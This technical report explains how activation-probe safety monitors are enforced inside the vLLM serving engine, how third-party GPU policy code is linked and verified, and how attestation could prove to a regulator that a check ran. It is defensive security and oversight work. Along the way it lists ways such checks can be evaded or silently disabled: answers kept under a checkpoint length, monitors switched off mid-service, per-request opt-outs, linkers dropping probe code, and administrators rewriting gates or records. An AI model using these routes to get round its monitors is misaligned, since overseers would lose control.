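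The capture is a small operation inside the compiled model that copies the whole batch's activations into a fixed area of GPU memory and writes the current step number into another. Both writes are ordinary GPU operations, so the CUDA graph includes them and every replay repeats them. LMSM also adds its capture settings to the key under which vLLM stores compiled models, so vLLM won't reuse a version compiled without the capture.

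The step number guards against old data. If the copying operation stopped running, the memory would still hold activations from an earlier step, and a probe would score them as if they were new. LMSM therefore compares the number in GPU memory with the number the host process expects. If the two differ, every affected request counts as a failure.

LMSM assigns each request its own slot and clears that slot when the engine admits the request. It finds the slot by the request's identifier, so the request keeps its evidence even when the engine moves it to a different row. After each forward pass, one GPU kernel per policy checks the step number, records which observations arrived and updates the evidence. The kernel can also end a response by forcing the end-of-text token. All this happens before the model computes its next token scores, and the GPU doesn't have to wait for the host.

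For cached and split prompts, LMSM observes only the prompt's last token, which vLLM computes even if the rest comes from the cache. The activations at that token depend on the tokens before it, so a probe there can still respond to the whole prompt. But a policy that uses the activations at every position of a cached prompt would need something like the reconstruction in FlashProve-Next.

When a request finishes, LMSM goes through its execution record, the list of which observations and evaluations took place, and assigns one of three outcomes in this order:

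1. Execution failed: the model processed a position without the required observation, or the request reached an evaluation point and the evaluation did not run.
2. Not reached: generation ended before an evaluation point.
3. Completed: every declared observation and evaluation took place.

The order matters because a short answer can also have a missing observation. If LMSM tested for "not reached" first, a policy that allows short answers would release that answer even though the capture had broken.

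A release gate then determines what the user gets. A failed request always gets a fixed refusal, whatever the probe's last score was. A request that did not reach its evaluation is handled as the policy specifies for that case, and a completed request gets the result of the evaluation. The prototype holds the entire response until generation ends, so a refusal can discard all of it. Throughput figures do not capture the delay this causes for users. At 50 tokens per second, a doctor would wait 20 seconds for the first word of a 1,000-token letter. Zhang and colleagues say the gate could instead release each token once the evaluations that cover it have finished, but a later refusal could not withdraw tokens already sent.

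### An answer that ends at token 40

Suppose the hospital uses a policy that evaluates once, after 64 generated tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested such a policy, which they call Checkpoint. It combines evidence from the prompt, tokens 1 to 32, and tokens 33 to 64.

A doctor asks whether a patient's chart mentions a penicillin allergy. The prompt has 900 tokens, and the engine takes the first 640 from its cache. LMSM observes the last prompt token, and the record shows that the observation arrived. The model then writes a 40-token answer, one token at a time. At every step, the capture runs, the step number matches, and the record gains another observation.

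Nothing has failed, because every position that the model processed has its observation and the request never reached an evaluation point. But the evaluation at token 64 did not happen, so LMSM records the request as "not reached" and applies the declared treatment: it either releases the answer with a note of the missed evaluation or refuses it. The table shows how the result would change if the request went differently.

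| What happened | Outcome | What the doctor receives |
|---|---|---|
| The answer ended at token 40 and all observations arrived | Not reached | The answer or a refusal, as the policy declares |
| The answer ended at token 40 and the observation for token 20 was missing | Execution failed | The fixed refusal |
| The answer ran to token 100 and no rule triggered at token 64 | Completed | The answer |
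| The answer ran to token 100 and a rule triggered a refusal at token 64 | Completed | The fixed refusal |
| The answer ran to token 100 but the evaluation at token 64 did not run | Execution failed | The fixed refusal |

The hospital could refuse to release short answers, but the service would then be useless for simple questions. Releasing them would leave answers of up to 63 tokens unevaluated. A user could then avoid evaluation by asking for short answers and putting them together. An application that could set the maximum response length could avoid evaluation for all its users by setting the limit to 63. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator sets such generation parameters, so the hospital would have to make sure that its server ignores the application's values.

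The other schedule, Anytime, closes most of this gap by evaluating after each generation step and acting the first time a score crosses its threshold. It intervened at a median of 14 tokens. It also refused more harmless requests, 5.2% against 3.1% for Checkpoint on a test set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. For a hospital where many answers are short, Anytime still looks like the better choice for the biological-weapons probe if doctors can accept the extra refusals.

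A completed outcome also doesn't mean that a check covered the whole answer. In the third row of the table, tokens 65 to 100 went out without evaluation, as the policy allowed. A regulator who saw only "completed" could easily assume that the whole answer was checked, so any report of the records should show the schedule next to the outcome.

### Tests with the mechanisms in place and removed

Zhang and colleagues tested separately whether LMSM applies a policy correctly and whether the policy recognises harmful text. To check that LMSM matches data and decisions to the right request, they submitted each of 852 prompts twice and limited answers to 512 tokens, so that requests kept entering and leaving the batch. They varied the number of simultaneous requests, the pattern of arrivals and the engine's settings. The 14 runs with probe policies each reused the rows of finished requests more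 than 1,500 times. Eight more runs used the transcoder and the sparse autoencoder. Across all 37,488 request executions, no evidence, state or decision reached the wrong request. This limits how common such errors can be in this workload but does not prove that they never happen.

With vLLM's default GPU kernels, the two copies of a prompt received different decisions in 0.8 to 6.3% of pairs under the probe policies. A forward pass produces slightly different numbers depending on which requests share the batch, and this can change both the generated text and a score close to its threshold. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which removes this effect but is somewhat slower, all 5,964 pairs received identical decisions. Someone investigating a refusal may therefore be unable to reproduce it by resubmitting the prompt under the default settings.

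The startup check refused all 11 unsupported configurations, including a compiled model without the capture. Another test bypassed the startup check to break the capture in a running service. It removed the capture for 384 requests and dropped one observation for each of another 32. All 416 failed closed, so the users would have received only the fixed refusal, and the other requests in the batch kept their own state. Across 5,704 requests with answers of one or two sentences, LMSM recorded "not reached" exactly when the answer ended before the checkpoint.

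The most informative experiment removed LMSM's own protections. Zhang and colleagues kept the same probes and rules but stored the evidence by batch row and no longer cleared it when a new request arrived. Under the Anytime policy, this changed 904 of 1,704 decisions. In 878 of those, the altered version answered a request that LMSM had refused from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The engine's ordinary handling of requests was enough to cancel most of the probes' effect, without any attack on the service or change to the probes.

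The same two changes affected the Checkpoint policy, but it did not release those answers. The mix-up left gaps in the execution records, so the affected requests counted as failures and received the fixed refusal. An execution record can therefore limit the damage from a bug it was not designed to find. But Anytime had no check that detected the changes, so whether a record helps depends on what the policy requires it to count.

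These tests cover only the faults their designers thought to introduce. They miss incorrect values, because the record counts observations and evaluations but does not check the values. A probe that nobody had refitted to the vendor's new weights would still produce a "completed" outcome. The hospital would need a separate test for this, such as regularly running prompts known to be dangerous or harmless and comparing their scores with the expected ones.

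Failing closed also means that a broken check interrupts service. If an update removed the capture and LMSM started anyway, every doctor would receive refusals. The hospital's staff would then be under pressure to turn the policy off, and they would be more likely to find the real fault if someone was monitoring the share of failed requests. Staff can monitor this because the execution record distinguishes a failure from a refusal by a rule, even though the user sees the same text in both cases.

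### The price of running the check

Zhang and colleagues measured speed on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with each request generating exactly 256 tokens. With vLLM's default optimisations on, every backend produced at least 96.4% as many tokens per second as vLLM does without LMSM. The main measurements used Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, for the probes and the transcoder, and Gemma-3-4B for the sparse autoencoder.

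Under the same Checkpoint policy, throughput was only 35 to 49% of native when a Python hook captured the activations, because the engine had to run in eager mode. Moving the evaluation to CPUs also reduced throughput. With 128 simultaneous requests, it fell to 22% of native for the transcoder and 17% for the sparse autoencoder, because the GPU had to wait each time the host process read a feature's value. On the GPU, LMSM computes only the features used in the rules, 15 of the transcoder's 163,840.

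The policy slows larger models proportionally less, because its work stays nearly constant while the forward pass grows. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters kept 98.6 to 99.4% of their speed with a policy of the same structure. These runs used made-up probe parameters, so they measure only speed.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes another system that builds monitors into vLLM's CUDA graphs, with similar results. On A100 GPUs, nine monitoring and steering programs, each running alone on models with up to 123 billion parameters, reduced throughput by an average of 1.84%. Changing the activations of a single layer increased the time between tokens by 1.2% in OrigaMI, by 154% in NNsight and by 443% in TransformerLens, two research tools that run in eager mode.

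The difference in speed creates a security risk. A hospital that used a Python hook correctly would have to leave CUDA graphs off and buy at least twice as many GPUs for the same traffic. An engineer trying to fix a slow service might eventually turn the graphs back on, which takes one setting in vLLM. The service would become much faster, but the hook would stop running and no error would appear. People have far less reason to disable a check that slows the service by 4%.

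Enforcing the Checkpoint policy greatly reduced harmful answers from Qwen3-4B. On 602 HarmBench prompts, Llama Guard 3 judged 39.4% of responses to be successful attacks when LMSM ran the policy without acting on it, and 3.3% when LMSM enforced it. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, the rate fell from 43.2% to 6.7%. Refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, rose from 0.8% to 3.1%.

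Enforcement reduced the rate of harmful responses whichever judge was used, though the size of the reduction varied. HarmBench's official classifier rated 50.1% of responses as harmful without enforcement and 8.4% with it. On 224 HarmBench prompts with new behaviours, none of them used in development, the rate under Llama Guard 3 fell from 36.2% to 2.2%. Checkpoint intervened on 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests, almost all of them open-ended.

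None of these prompts came from an attacker who had adapted to the probes. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which inputs crafted against a particular monitor evaded it, and they treat resistance to such attacks as a property of the backend. The figures therefore suggest what the hospital would lose if the probe stopped running, but a determined attacker could probably do better than 3.3% against an intact probe.

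The hospital's separate text filter would still be useful. With a different model, WildGuard, as the judge, the share of harmful releases on HarmBench was 3.3% with Llama Guard 3 as an output filter, 1.7% with Checkpoint and 0.5% with both. Running both took about as long as running the filter alone, because when Checkpoint stopped a request, the filter only had to process a short refusal.

### Monitors that the operator can switch off while serving

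The techniques that reduce a monitor's overhead can also make it easy to remove. In OrigaMI, each monitor is a set of operations in the CUDA graph, and the operator can disable them through the serving interface in microseconds, between two steps. The alternative, restarting vLLM, took 28 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds with larger ones, and it interrupts every request. Blum and colleagues present the fast switch as an advantage, which it is for research or for monitors with high overhead.

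Operators also have a reason to use the switch when the service is busy. In one experiment, five sparse autoencoders ran beside a 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs and took up 11.5 gigabytes of memory on each. Disabling them raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning their memory to the engine raised it by a further 20%. An operator with a long queue of waiting doctors could gain that capacity at once by turning off the monitoring.

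Individual requests can also opt out. OrigaMI keeps one bit for each pair of request and monitor, and the monitor acts on the request only if that bit is set, so a request's configuration can exclude a monitor. The monitor's GPU kernel still runs, because other requests in the batch may need it, but it skips the excluded rows. A record that showed only whether the kernel ran would miss the exclusion. LMSM's record tracks each request, and its requests cannot choose or change backends, rules or policies.

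vLLM's own interface for adjusting token scores combines a fixed set of programs with an optional effect. The operator cannot add or remove these programs after the engine has loaded. But each program decides for itself which requests it applies to, and vLLM gives the example of a program that acts only when the caller supplies a particular argument. A check built this way should ignore the caller's arguments and report that it applies to every request. Otherwise it has the same weakness as the guardrail options that the hospital's developers could leave out of a request.

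OrigaMI handles one kind of incomplete evidence well. Some monitors need attention scores, the weights a model places on earlier tokens, but fast engines discard them during the computation. OrigaMI saves the scores above a threshold in a buffer of limited size. If the buffer overflows, OrigaMI marks the output for that request as incomplete instead of silently dropping scores. The buffer never overflowed in the paper's experiments, but a policy built on those scores could treat the mark as a failed observation and refuse the request.

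### What LMSM takes on trust

LMSM's guarantee covers only the engine settings that its startup check accepts. The prototype works with version 0.19 of vLLM and excludes speculative decoding, in which the engine guesses several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects them. With speculative decoding, a request has several rows at once, some for tokens that will never appear in the answer, so a check that counts each row as one token would miscount the tokens.

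The prototype also excludes tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, the usual ways of spreading a model or its traffic over several GPUs, so a hospital whose model was too large for one GPU could not use it. OrigaMI ran its monitors on models spread over two and eight GPUs, so capture inside the graph is feasible with several GPUs. Someone would still have to build and test execution records that stay correct across all of them.

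The safety check has to be ported again for each new version of the engine. FlashProve-Next already integrates with vLLM 0.33, and vLLM now checks custom score-adjusting programs against a newer internal interface than the one LMSM supports. The strict startup check is the right response to an unfamiliar version, but it may force the hospital to choose between a security update for the engine and the safety check. The contract with the policy author should settle who ports the safety check and how quickly.

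Zhang and colleagues also limit the study to single requests. They leave conversation history, retrieved documents and tool output to future work, though all three can contain text from an attacker. The hospital's application puts patient records into its prompts, so the hospital would need to run its own tests of the probe on that kind of input.

Zhang and colleagues' largest assumption is that the operator and every installed component, from the model to LMSM itself, can be trusted. LMSM has no kernel-style isolation from the rest of the serving system, and the execution records come from the same software they describe.

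A host administrator could therefore alter the gate to release everything, or alter the code that writes the records to mark every request as "completed". The operator could presumably disable the check without changing any code, by running LMSM in a kind of dry-run mode with the policy's actions suppressed, as Zhang and colleagues did for their baseline. Each intervention's record includes the policy version, but a policy that never intervenes leaves no such record, so a regulator would have to ask which policy had been running.

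The LMSM paper suggests running the gate and its records in trusted hardware so that the vendor and the regulator would have to trust the hospital less, but it doesn't implement this. Until someone does, an honest hospital can use LMSM to detect that its probe has stopped running, but the vendor and the regulator have to rely on the hospital's word.

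## Link policy code written by someone else

The hospital's probe has to run inside the serving engine or right beside it, but a third company wrote the probe, so a program called a linker has to join that company's compiled code to the engine's. Each compiled file, or object file, contains machine code, a list of the names it defines and a list of the names it uses from other files. The linker matches each used name to its definition across all the files and fills in the addresses.

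Matching names is a weak check. If the engine calls a function named `screen_row`, the linker accepts any function with that name, including one that always returns "allow".

### Plugins on the host

Many host programs link some of their code only when they start or while they are running. A shared library is compiled code linked in this way, and a plugin is usually a shared library that the operator chooses. Once loaded, a plugin shares the process's memory and authority. The hospital's engine process holds prompts with patient details and can access the model's weights, so a policy module loaded as a plugin could read both. If the process can open network connections, the module could also send the weights out. A module in a separate process with fewer permissions could not send them out this way. Like any inlined monitor, the plugin is also unprotected from the engine.

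*NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) describes the risks of ordinary plugins in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs. These plugins can choose NCCL's communication settings, record its performance, carry its network traffic and set its runtime parameters, but NCCL neither verifies nor isolates their code. Memory and locking bugs in NCCL's own inspector plugin have crashed production training jobs. Zheng also wrote a plugin that deliberately read through a null pointer, and it crashed the whole job. A similar bug in the hospital's module would stop the engine, and removing the module might be the fastest way to restore service.

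Speed is the usual argument for taking this risk. Zheng estimates that consulting a separate process adds microseconds, whereas a policy inside the process adds about a tenth of a microsecond. The difference can matter in NCCL, where a small exchange between GPUs takes about 32 microseconds. Nobody would notice it in the hospital's text filter, because a model generating 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds per token. Speed is therefore no reason to move the text filter or the message monitor into the engine.

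### From the author's compiler to the running GPU kernel

The probe's arithmetic runs on the GPU, which has its own linking process. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programming, offers three ways to build the code, which NVIDIA compares in an article. In whole-program compilation, the compiler gets all the GPU code in one file and optimises it together. Separate compilation produces pieces called relocatable device code, which a device linker joins later but cannot fully optimise as a whole. With link-time optimisation, each object carries an intermediate form of the code, and the linker merges these forms, optimises the result and produces machine instructions. This lets the policy author deliver a fast component without handing over its source.

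Suppose the author writes `screen_row`, which multiplies one request's activations by the probe's weights and stores the score. It reaches the GPU in five steps:

1. The author compiles the function into an object for link-time optimisation.
2. The author sends the object to whoever builds the hospital's engine.
3. The builder gives this object and the engine's own GPU code to the device linker, either in advance or each time the engine starts. The linker may copy the function's body into the GPU kernel that calls it, which is known as inlining. It produces one image of machine code.
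4. The engine passes the image to the CUDA driver, which loads it onto the GPU.
5. The engine launches the GPU kernel, often as part of a recorded CUDA graph.

The table shows what the standard tools verify along the way.

| Step | Names | Resource use | Author | Whether anything calls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile | The compiler checks names inside the author's code and leaves outside names open | The compiler sees this component alone | No check | Unknown, since the caller is in other code |
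| Deliver | No check | No check | Only if the builder verifies a signature | No check |
| Link | Every name the code needs must have a definition | The linker checks the GPU type and toolkit version, but not how components share memory or wait for each other | No check | Not required, and the linker may remove unused code |
| Load | The engine looks up GPU kernels by name, but not the functions inside them | The image must suit the GPU | No check | No check |
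| Run | No check | The launch fails if the GPU kernel exceeds the hardware's limits | No check | Known only if the software records it |

The "author" column is nearly empty because these tools are designed to build working programs. NVIDIA's *nvJitLink* (2026), the guide to a library that links GPU code at run time, lists errors for a mismatched GPU architecture, an outdated library and the wrong type of input. None of its options or error codes concerns who produced an input.

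The guide also guarantees compatibility for link-time-optimised objects only within one major CUDA release. If the hospital moved to the next major release, it would need a new object from the policy author. Until it arrived, the link would fail unless somebody supplied another function called `screen_row`, and an engineer who just wanted to get the new engine running might write one that allows everything.

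### Five mismatched links

Even when every name matches and every author is honest, the linked parts may not work together. Guo and Miao (2026) tested this in *PipeLink* with a GPU kernel for training mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some parts of the network. They divided the kernel among four owners, responsible for the overall framework, communication between GPUs, matrix multiplication and an activation function. The parts run at the same time and pass each other blocks of numbers called tiles, so each owner's code depends on tile sizes that other owners chose.

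In each of five tests, Guo and Miao changed a different size constant belonging to one owner, rebuilt only that owner's part, and linked it with the other owners' unchanged objects. Ordinary device linking accepted all five combinations. Three of the resulting GPU kernels hung, and the other two finished without an error but left part of their output unwritten.

The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because the experimenters chose changes that would create a mismatch. For a policy module, missing output is more dangerous than a hang, which stops the service. If the unwritten part contained the probe's scores, the engine could act on a score left over from an earlier request. Zhang and colleagues' LMSM uses startup checks and step numbers to look for faults of this kind in its own captures.

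GPU components use fixed positions in a very small shared space. A thread block, a group of GPU threads that run together, has at most 227 kibibytes of fast shared memory and 16 named barriers, where threads wait for one another. Independently written components each start at memory offset 0 and barrier 1, so they collide when combined unchanged. The ordinary linker does not detect the collision because an object file lists names but not the barriers or shared memory its code uses.

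### Contracts between components

PipeLink adds the missing information as a contract attached to each object. The contract states what the component requires, such as an amount of memory, a number of threads, the functions it calls and any sizes it relies on. It also states what the component promises to others, such as the functions it exports and the sizes it sets. PipeLink then links the components in four steps:

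1. It compares the contracts. If two of them conflict, it rejects the combination and names which of 44 clauses failed and the facts that disagree.
2. A constraint solver assigns positions in the shared space so that components in use at the same time do not overlap.
3. It generates the code that connects the components and moves data between them.
4. NVIDIA's linker joins everything and turns the assigned positions into constants in the machine code.

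With contracts, all five size changes linked correctly, because PipeLink passed the new size to every component that used it. It also rejected seven combinations that could not work, including a communication component that supported only one number format in a GPU kernel built for another. Across 51 timed configurations, the linked kernels ran within 0.2% of the speed of the same sources compiled as one unit, so speed is no reason to skip the checks. The checks do require extra work from the four code owners, who wrote 327 annotation statements to accompany 3,482 lines of code.

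For the hospital, a contract could state that `screen_row` expects 4,096 numbers per token in a particular format. If an engine update changed the row length, the link would fail with an explanation, whereas an ordinary link might produce a probe that reads the wrong numbers. The contract would still not detect that the vendor had changed the weights and nobody had refitted the probe.

These contracts help authors who want their parts to work together. PipeLink measures some facts from the compiled code, such as the sizes of data types and the names an object defines, but it relies on the author to state how long a buffer stays in use or which protocol a component follows. It compares contracts with each other, not with the code. Guo and Miao acknowledge that a component that accesses memory outside what it claims can still produce a wrong kernel, so they keep numerical tests and memory-checking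 tools. A hostile author could therefore write an acceptable contract for code that overwrites the probe's scores.

PipeLink also makes components easy to replace. In one test, a separate owner wrote a new activation component without access to the other owners' implementation code. It linked into all 24 versions of the training kernel with nothing else changed, and it passed every numerical check. This would help a hospital that wanted to change suppliers. But a version of `screen_row` that always returned a low score could satisfy the same contract, and PipeLink would then accept it.

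### Policy code that nothing calls

PipeLink drops exported functions that nothing calls, as ordinary linkers do with unreferenced code, so that one package can serve several GPU kernels that each need different parts of it. As a result, a policy module can have a valid signature and a correct contract, appear in the list of inputs, and still be absent from the image. This happens if a developer removes the only call to it or a build option leaves that call out.

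Some settings can also cause the linker to remove code. With NVIDIA's run-time linking library, the builder can list the GPU kernels and variables that the program uses, and the linker may remove any that are not on the list. *Dead Code Elimination*, a page from an unofficial reverse-engineering guide, describes similar behaviour in NVIDIA's standard device linker, where the list can come from the host compiler or the user. If the probe is a separate GPU kernel and the list omits it, the linker could remove it without any change to the source code. These settings therefore belong in the policy module's protected configuration.

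Link-time optimisation might remove a check's result even if the check still runs. gmarkall (2024) noted in *CUDA*, a bug report on a Python-based GPU compiler, that this optimisation had previously dropped whole GPU kernels and now also seemed to remove variables that recorded errors. The GPU code only wrote to these variables, and the host read them after the kernel had finished, so they looked unnecessary from the GPU code alone. A variable in which the probe records "refuse" for the host to read would look unnecessary for the same reason. The builder should mark it as used, and the host should treat a missing variable as a failed check.

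Searching the image for the name `screen_row` is not a reliable test. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *WARPGUARD* that a call in the source code can vanish when the compiler inlines the function. The probe could then run on every pass without appearing under its own name. The name can also survive in the image when nothing calls the function.

A better presence test checks the linked image's behavior. The builder can supply some activations that must lead to refusal and others that must lead to approval, then compare both the scores and the final decisions with the expected ones. The test should use the same GPU kernels and CUDA graphs as real requests. The builder should also build the engine without the probe call and confirm that the test fails. If it passes, it is measuring something else, perhaps a refusal by the model itself.

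### Policy code that passes a verifier

eBPF provides a way to check the policy's code as well as its declared interface. It is a restricted program format that began in the Linux kernel. Before an eBPF program can run, a verifier analyses its possible paths and rejects it unless every memory access is permitted and the program is certain to end. A compiler then turns the accepted program into machine code.

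NCCLbpf puts an eBPF verifier and compiler inside an ordinary NCCL plugin. Zheng tested the verifier on 14 programs. It accepted the seven safe ones and rejected the seven unsafe ones before they could run. Each unsafe program had a different fault, such as an endless loop, a division by zero or a write to a read-only field. One had the same null-pointer bug that crashed the native plugin. Verification takes 1 to 5 milliseconds when the program loads, and each later decision takes 80 to 130 nanoseconds longer than the same logic in native code.

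A GPU needs additional rules. Its threads run in groups of 32, called warps, that normally follow the same instructions. If a policy sends threads in one warp down different branches, they slow each other down and may deadlock. The gpu_ext verifier, by Zheng and colleagues, tracks which values are the same across a warp and lets only those values determine branches, loop lengths and which entry of a shared table to update. It also prohibits GPU-wide barriers and limits the number of instructions and memory operations at each point where a policy can run. These limits are needed because GPUs don't isolate policy code, so a single endless loop can halt the whole device.

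Three performance-measurement tools slowed a language model's prompt processing by 3 to 14% when built on gpu_ext and by 85 to 93% when built on NVBit, NVIDIA's system for inserting code into GPU programs.

Neither system could run the hospital's probe without changes. NCCLbpf policies choose communication settings, while gpu_ext policies manage memory, scheduling and performance measurement. eBPF also has no floating-point arithmetic, so the engine would have to provide a trusted function to compute the probe's score. The verified policy could then compare the score with a threshold and decide what to do. This would let the policy author revise the decision rules fairly often with little risk of crashing the engine.

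The verifier does not check whether a policy's decisions are good, so it would pass a safety policy that allowed every request. Zheng wrote a policy that forced NCCL to use a single communication channel. It passed verification and then reduced throughput by 87 to 95%.

NCCLbpf, like gpu_ext, depends on trusting whoever loads the policy. Zheng expects platform operators, not untrusted customers, to write the policies. Zheng's guarantee excludes wrong decisions, exhausted resources and bugs in the verifier. The hospital would want eBPF verification because it protects the host from a faulty policy. The regulator also needs the policy to be protected from the host, which verification does not do. Even a verified policy shares the NCCL process with any native plugins the operator loads, and those could overwrite its data.

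### Replacing a policy while the service runs

The hospital will need to update its policies, preferably without interrupting doctors. NCCLbpf replaces a running policy by verifying the new program, compiling it, and then changing the pointer NCCL uses to call the policy. The whole process takes about 9.4 milliseconds, including 1.07 microseconds to change the pointer. Zheng made 400,000 continuous calls and none were lost. If the new program fails verification, the old one stays in place, so a policy is always in force.

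Calls already in progress finish under the old policy, and different threads may briefly use different versions. Zheng considers this acceptable because NCCL's decisions are independent of each other, but the probe's decisions may not be. If the probe builds up evidence over a whole answer, replacing it halfway through could add the new probe's scores to the old one's and compare the sum with a threshold that suits neither. It would be safer for the engine to keep the old version and use it for requests that started with it until they finish. For an urgent fix, the engine could instead end the affected requests with a refusal.

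Zheng's test shows that every call got an answer from some policy. It does not show that anyone had authorised the new policy, because the steps verify the program's safety and not its origin. The hospital would have to add a signature check before the pointer changes. It should also reject any version older than the current one. Otherwise somebody could reinstall an earlier policy that has a known weakness but still has a valid signature.

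Updates to settings need the same treatment as updates to code. With gpu_ext, an administrator can change thresholds and sampling rates while applications run, without changing the policy program or its hash.

A probe that the linker has inlined into a GPU kernel has no pointer to change, so the hospital would need to link a new image to replace it. Any CUDA graph recorded earlier would keep launching the old code until the engine recorded a new graph. The simplest solution is to start a second copy of the engine with the new image, run the presence test on it and then move new requests across. This needs spare GPUs for a few minutes, but it avoids altering a GPU kernel that is in use.

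### Binding a policy to its code by digest

A file's digest, or hash, shows whether it is the file that somebody tested, whereas a signature shows only that a key holder approved it. A one-line replacement for `screen_row` would have a different digest, so checking the digest would catch a replacement that checks of names and contracts miss.

Santos-Grueiro's WARPGUARD, from June 2026, uses digests to tie a policy to a compiled GPU program. A July 2026 paper gives the same name to a separate system. Santos-Grueiro's system defends against an attacker whose input triggers a memory bug in GPU code and changes which code runs next. If the engine finds `screen_row` through an address stored in GPU memory, such an attacker could overwrite that address and make the program skip the probe.

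WARPGUARD analyses the machine code and lists the permitted destinations for each such jump, where it can recover them. It checks the destination before the program jumps and stops the GPU kernel if the destination is not on the list. A list is correct only for the program it came from, so each jump gets an identifier computed by hashing the program's digest, the GPU architecture, the start of the function, the position of the instruction and the type of jump. If an enforcement setting requires a particular policy digest and the policy has a different one, WARPGUARD aborts before using the policy. One version of the tool patches programs in advance, and its patching instructions also include the program's digest and the exact bytes that should be present. If either differs, the tool does not apply the patch.

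When somebody rebuilds the engine, the hospital can see at once that the old policy no longer matches. Without the binding, the old policy might still load and check the wrong places.

WARPGUARD would be difficult to use in production. Its most general version added about 800 to 930% to the running time of longer workloads. Nearly all of that came from the tool that inserts the checks. The patching version avoids that tool, but it found places it could protect in only 17 of 59 compiled programs. With any list of permitted destinations, an attacker can also still switch between those on the list, and 45 of the lists that WARPGUARD recovered contained more than one. If an engine stored the addresses of a "check" function and a "skip the check" function for the same jump, both would be permitted. A direct call to the probe avoids this problem because its destination is part of the code.

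Santos-Grueiro assumes that the host process, the CUDA driver, the GPU's firmware and the program that generates the policy are all trustworthy, and leaves code integrity out of scope. He also assumes that the attacker can corrupt ordinary GPU memory but cannot change the host's state. That last assumption does not hold against the hospital's administrators. The digest comparison runs on the host, so an administrator could replace the expected digest along with the module, or remove the comparison.

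Even if the host is honest, the hospital has to decide which bytes to hash. Link-time optimisation rewrites the author's object, so the object's digest will not match any part of the final image. The builder needs one digest for the object on delivery and another for the linked image. NVIDIA's library returns the linked image to the program that requested the link, and that program can compute the second digest before passing the image to the CUDA driver.

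A GPU kernel can also change after that point. gpu_ext intercepts GPU code as an application loads it, adds jumps to its policies and loads the altered version, without restarting the application. An administrator with the same access could alter or remove the call to the probe, and the image on disk would still have the right digest. If the hospital uses such a tool, the startup program has to verify the tool's configuration too.

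### A procedure for the hospital

The hospital could combine these measures as follows:

1. **Require a signed module.** The policy author signs one package that contains the compiled object, the probe's weights, the default thresholds, the contract and a version number. The builder gets the author's public key separately from the package, verifies the signature before linking and rejects versions older than the one in use.
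2. **Pin the digest.** The hospital reviews and tests a particular package, records its digest and accepts no other. A signature alone would not stop the policy author from signing a weaker version and sending it as a routine update.
3. **Declare the interface.** The contract states which layer the probe reads, the number and format of the values, the model version it was fitted to, and the memory and threads it needs. The builder compares these with the engine's own declarations and stops if they disagree. The engine should call the probe directly, and the linker's settings should mark the probe's GPU kernels and result variables as used.
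4. **Test for presence after linking.** The builder runs the known refusals and approvals on the finished image, and confirms that the test fails on an image without the probe. Only then does the builder record the image's digest, together with the versions of the linker and the driver.
5. **Refuse to start on a mismatch.** At every start, the engine's launcher compares the image, the probe's weights and the current settings with the recorded digests, and repeats a short form of the presence test. If anything differs or is missing, the engine does not accept requests. The application's developers should have no write access to the launcher or the recorded digests.

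The hospital should also keep the last approved image and its matching settings ready to run. If a start fails, staff can then switch to that image faster than they could build an engine without the probe.

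## Prove to an outsider that the check ran

The hospital's launcher compares digests before the engine accepts any requests. But the hospital controls the launcher, so the regulator has to trust the hospital that the comparison took place. The regulator could send test prompts and count the refusals, but the hospital might turn the check on for the test and off afterwards.

An outsider also can't tell from a refusal which part of a service produced it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a conceptual paper on the hidden steering of chatbots, proves this with a short construction. Suppose a model would refuse a certain prompt 20% of the time and answer it 80% of the time. A layer behind the model multiplies the probability of refusing by four and divides the probability of answering by four, so the service refuses 80% of the time. A different model that refuses 80% of the time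 without any extra layer would look the same from outside. The construction works for any target probabilities, as long as the original model could produce every output the target includes.

The regulator therefore needs evidence that comes from inside the service and that the hospital cannot rewrite. In remote attestation, hardware provides this evidence by signing a statement with a key that the hospital's administrators cannot read.

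### The attestation exchange

RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of remote attestation, divides the work among three main roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. At the hospital, the attester would be a confidential VM containing the serving engine and the policy module. A testing laboratory could run the verifier. The relying parties would include the regulator and the vendor, who wants to know that the biological-weapons probe is running.

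Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe an exchange of this kind for Intel's confidential VMs and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. In the hospital it would go as follows:

1. The engine's builder gives the verifier the expected measurement of the VM image, known as a reference value.
2. The host launches the VM, and Intel's hardware and firmware measure the image.
3. Whoever starts the exchange sends a request together with a nonce, a random value that nobody has used before.
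4. The VM answers the request. It then hashes the input, the output and anything else the evidence should cover, and places the hashes and the nonce in a part of the report reserved for the program's own data.
5. The processor computes a keyed checksum over the launch measurement and the program's data. A separate Intel enclave verifies the checksum and issues a signed document, the quote.
6. The verifier checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates from the signing key up to Intel.
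7. The verifier compares the nonce with the one in the request and the measurement with the reference value. It also recomputes the hashes from its own copies of the input and output.
8. The relying party receives the result and decides what to do.

A valid signature shows only that genuine hardware produced the quote. A VM with no policy module would get an equally valid signature, so the regulator must also compare the quote with a reference value. The regulator also needs reason to believe that the reference value belongs to an image containing the check, so someone has to review the code and build the image from it.

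The regulator cannot take part in every doctor's request, but PAL\*M lets one party start the exchange and pass the quote to a verifier later. However, if the hospital's own application chooses the nonces, the regulator cannot tell from them how old a quote is. The regulator could publish a new random value every hour and require each quote to include the latest one, which would prove that the quote was produced after that value was published.

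### What the signature has to cover

Camargo suggests that an attestation should cover hashes of the model's weights, the inference policy, the settings for choosing tokens and the serving code, and include a time. Evidence about a particular answer must also cover the input and output. The table compares two published designs: Proof-of-Guardrail, which Jin and colleagues built for AI agents, and PAL\*M's evidence for a single answer.

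| Item | What the hospital could do if the evidence left it out | Proof-of-Guardrail | PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving code | Run an engine that never calls the check | Covers the program around the agent, but not the agent | Covers the VM image |
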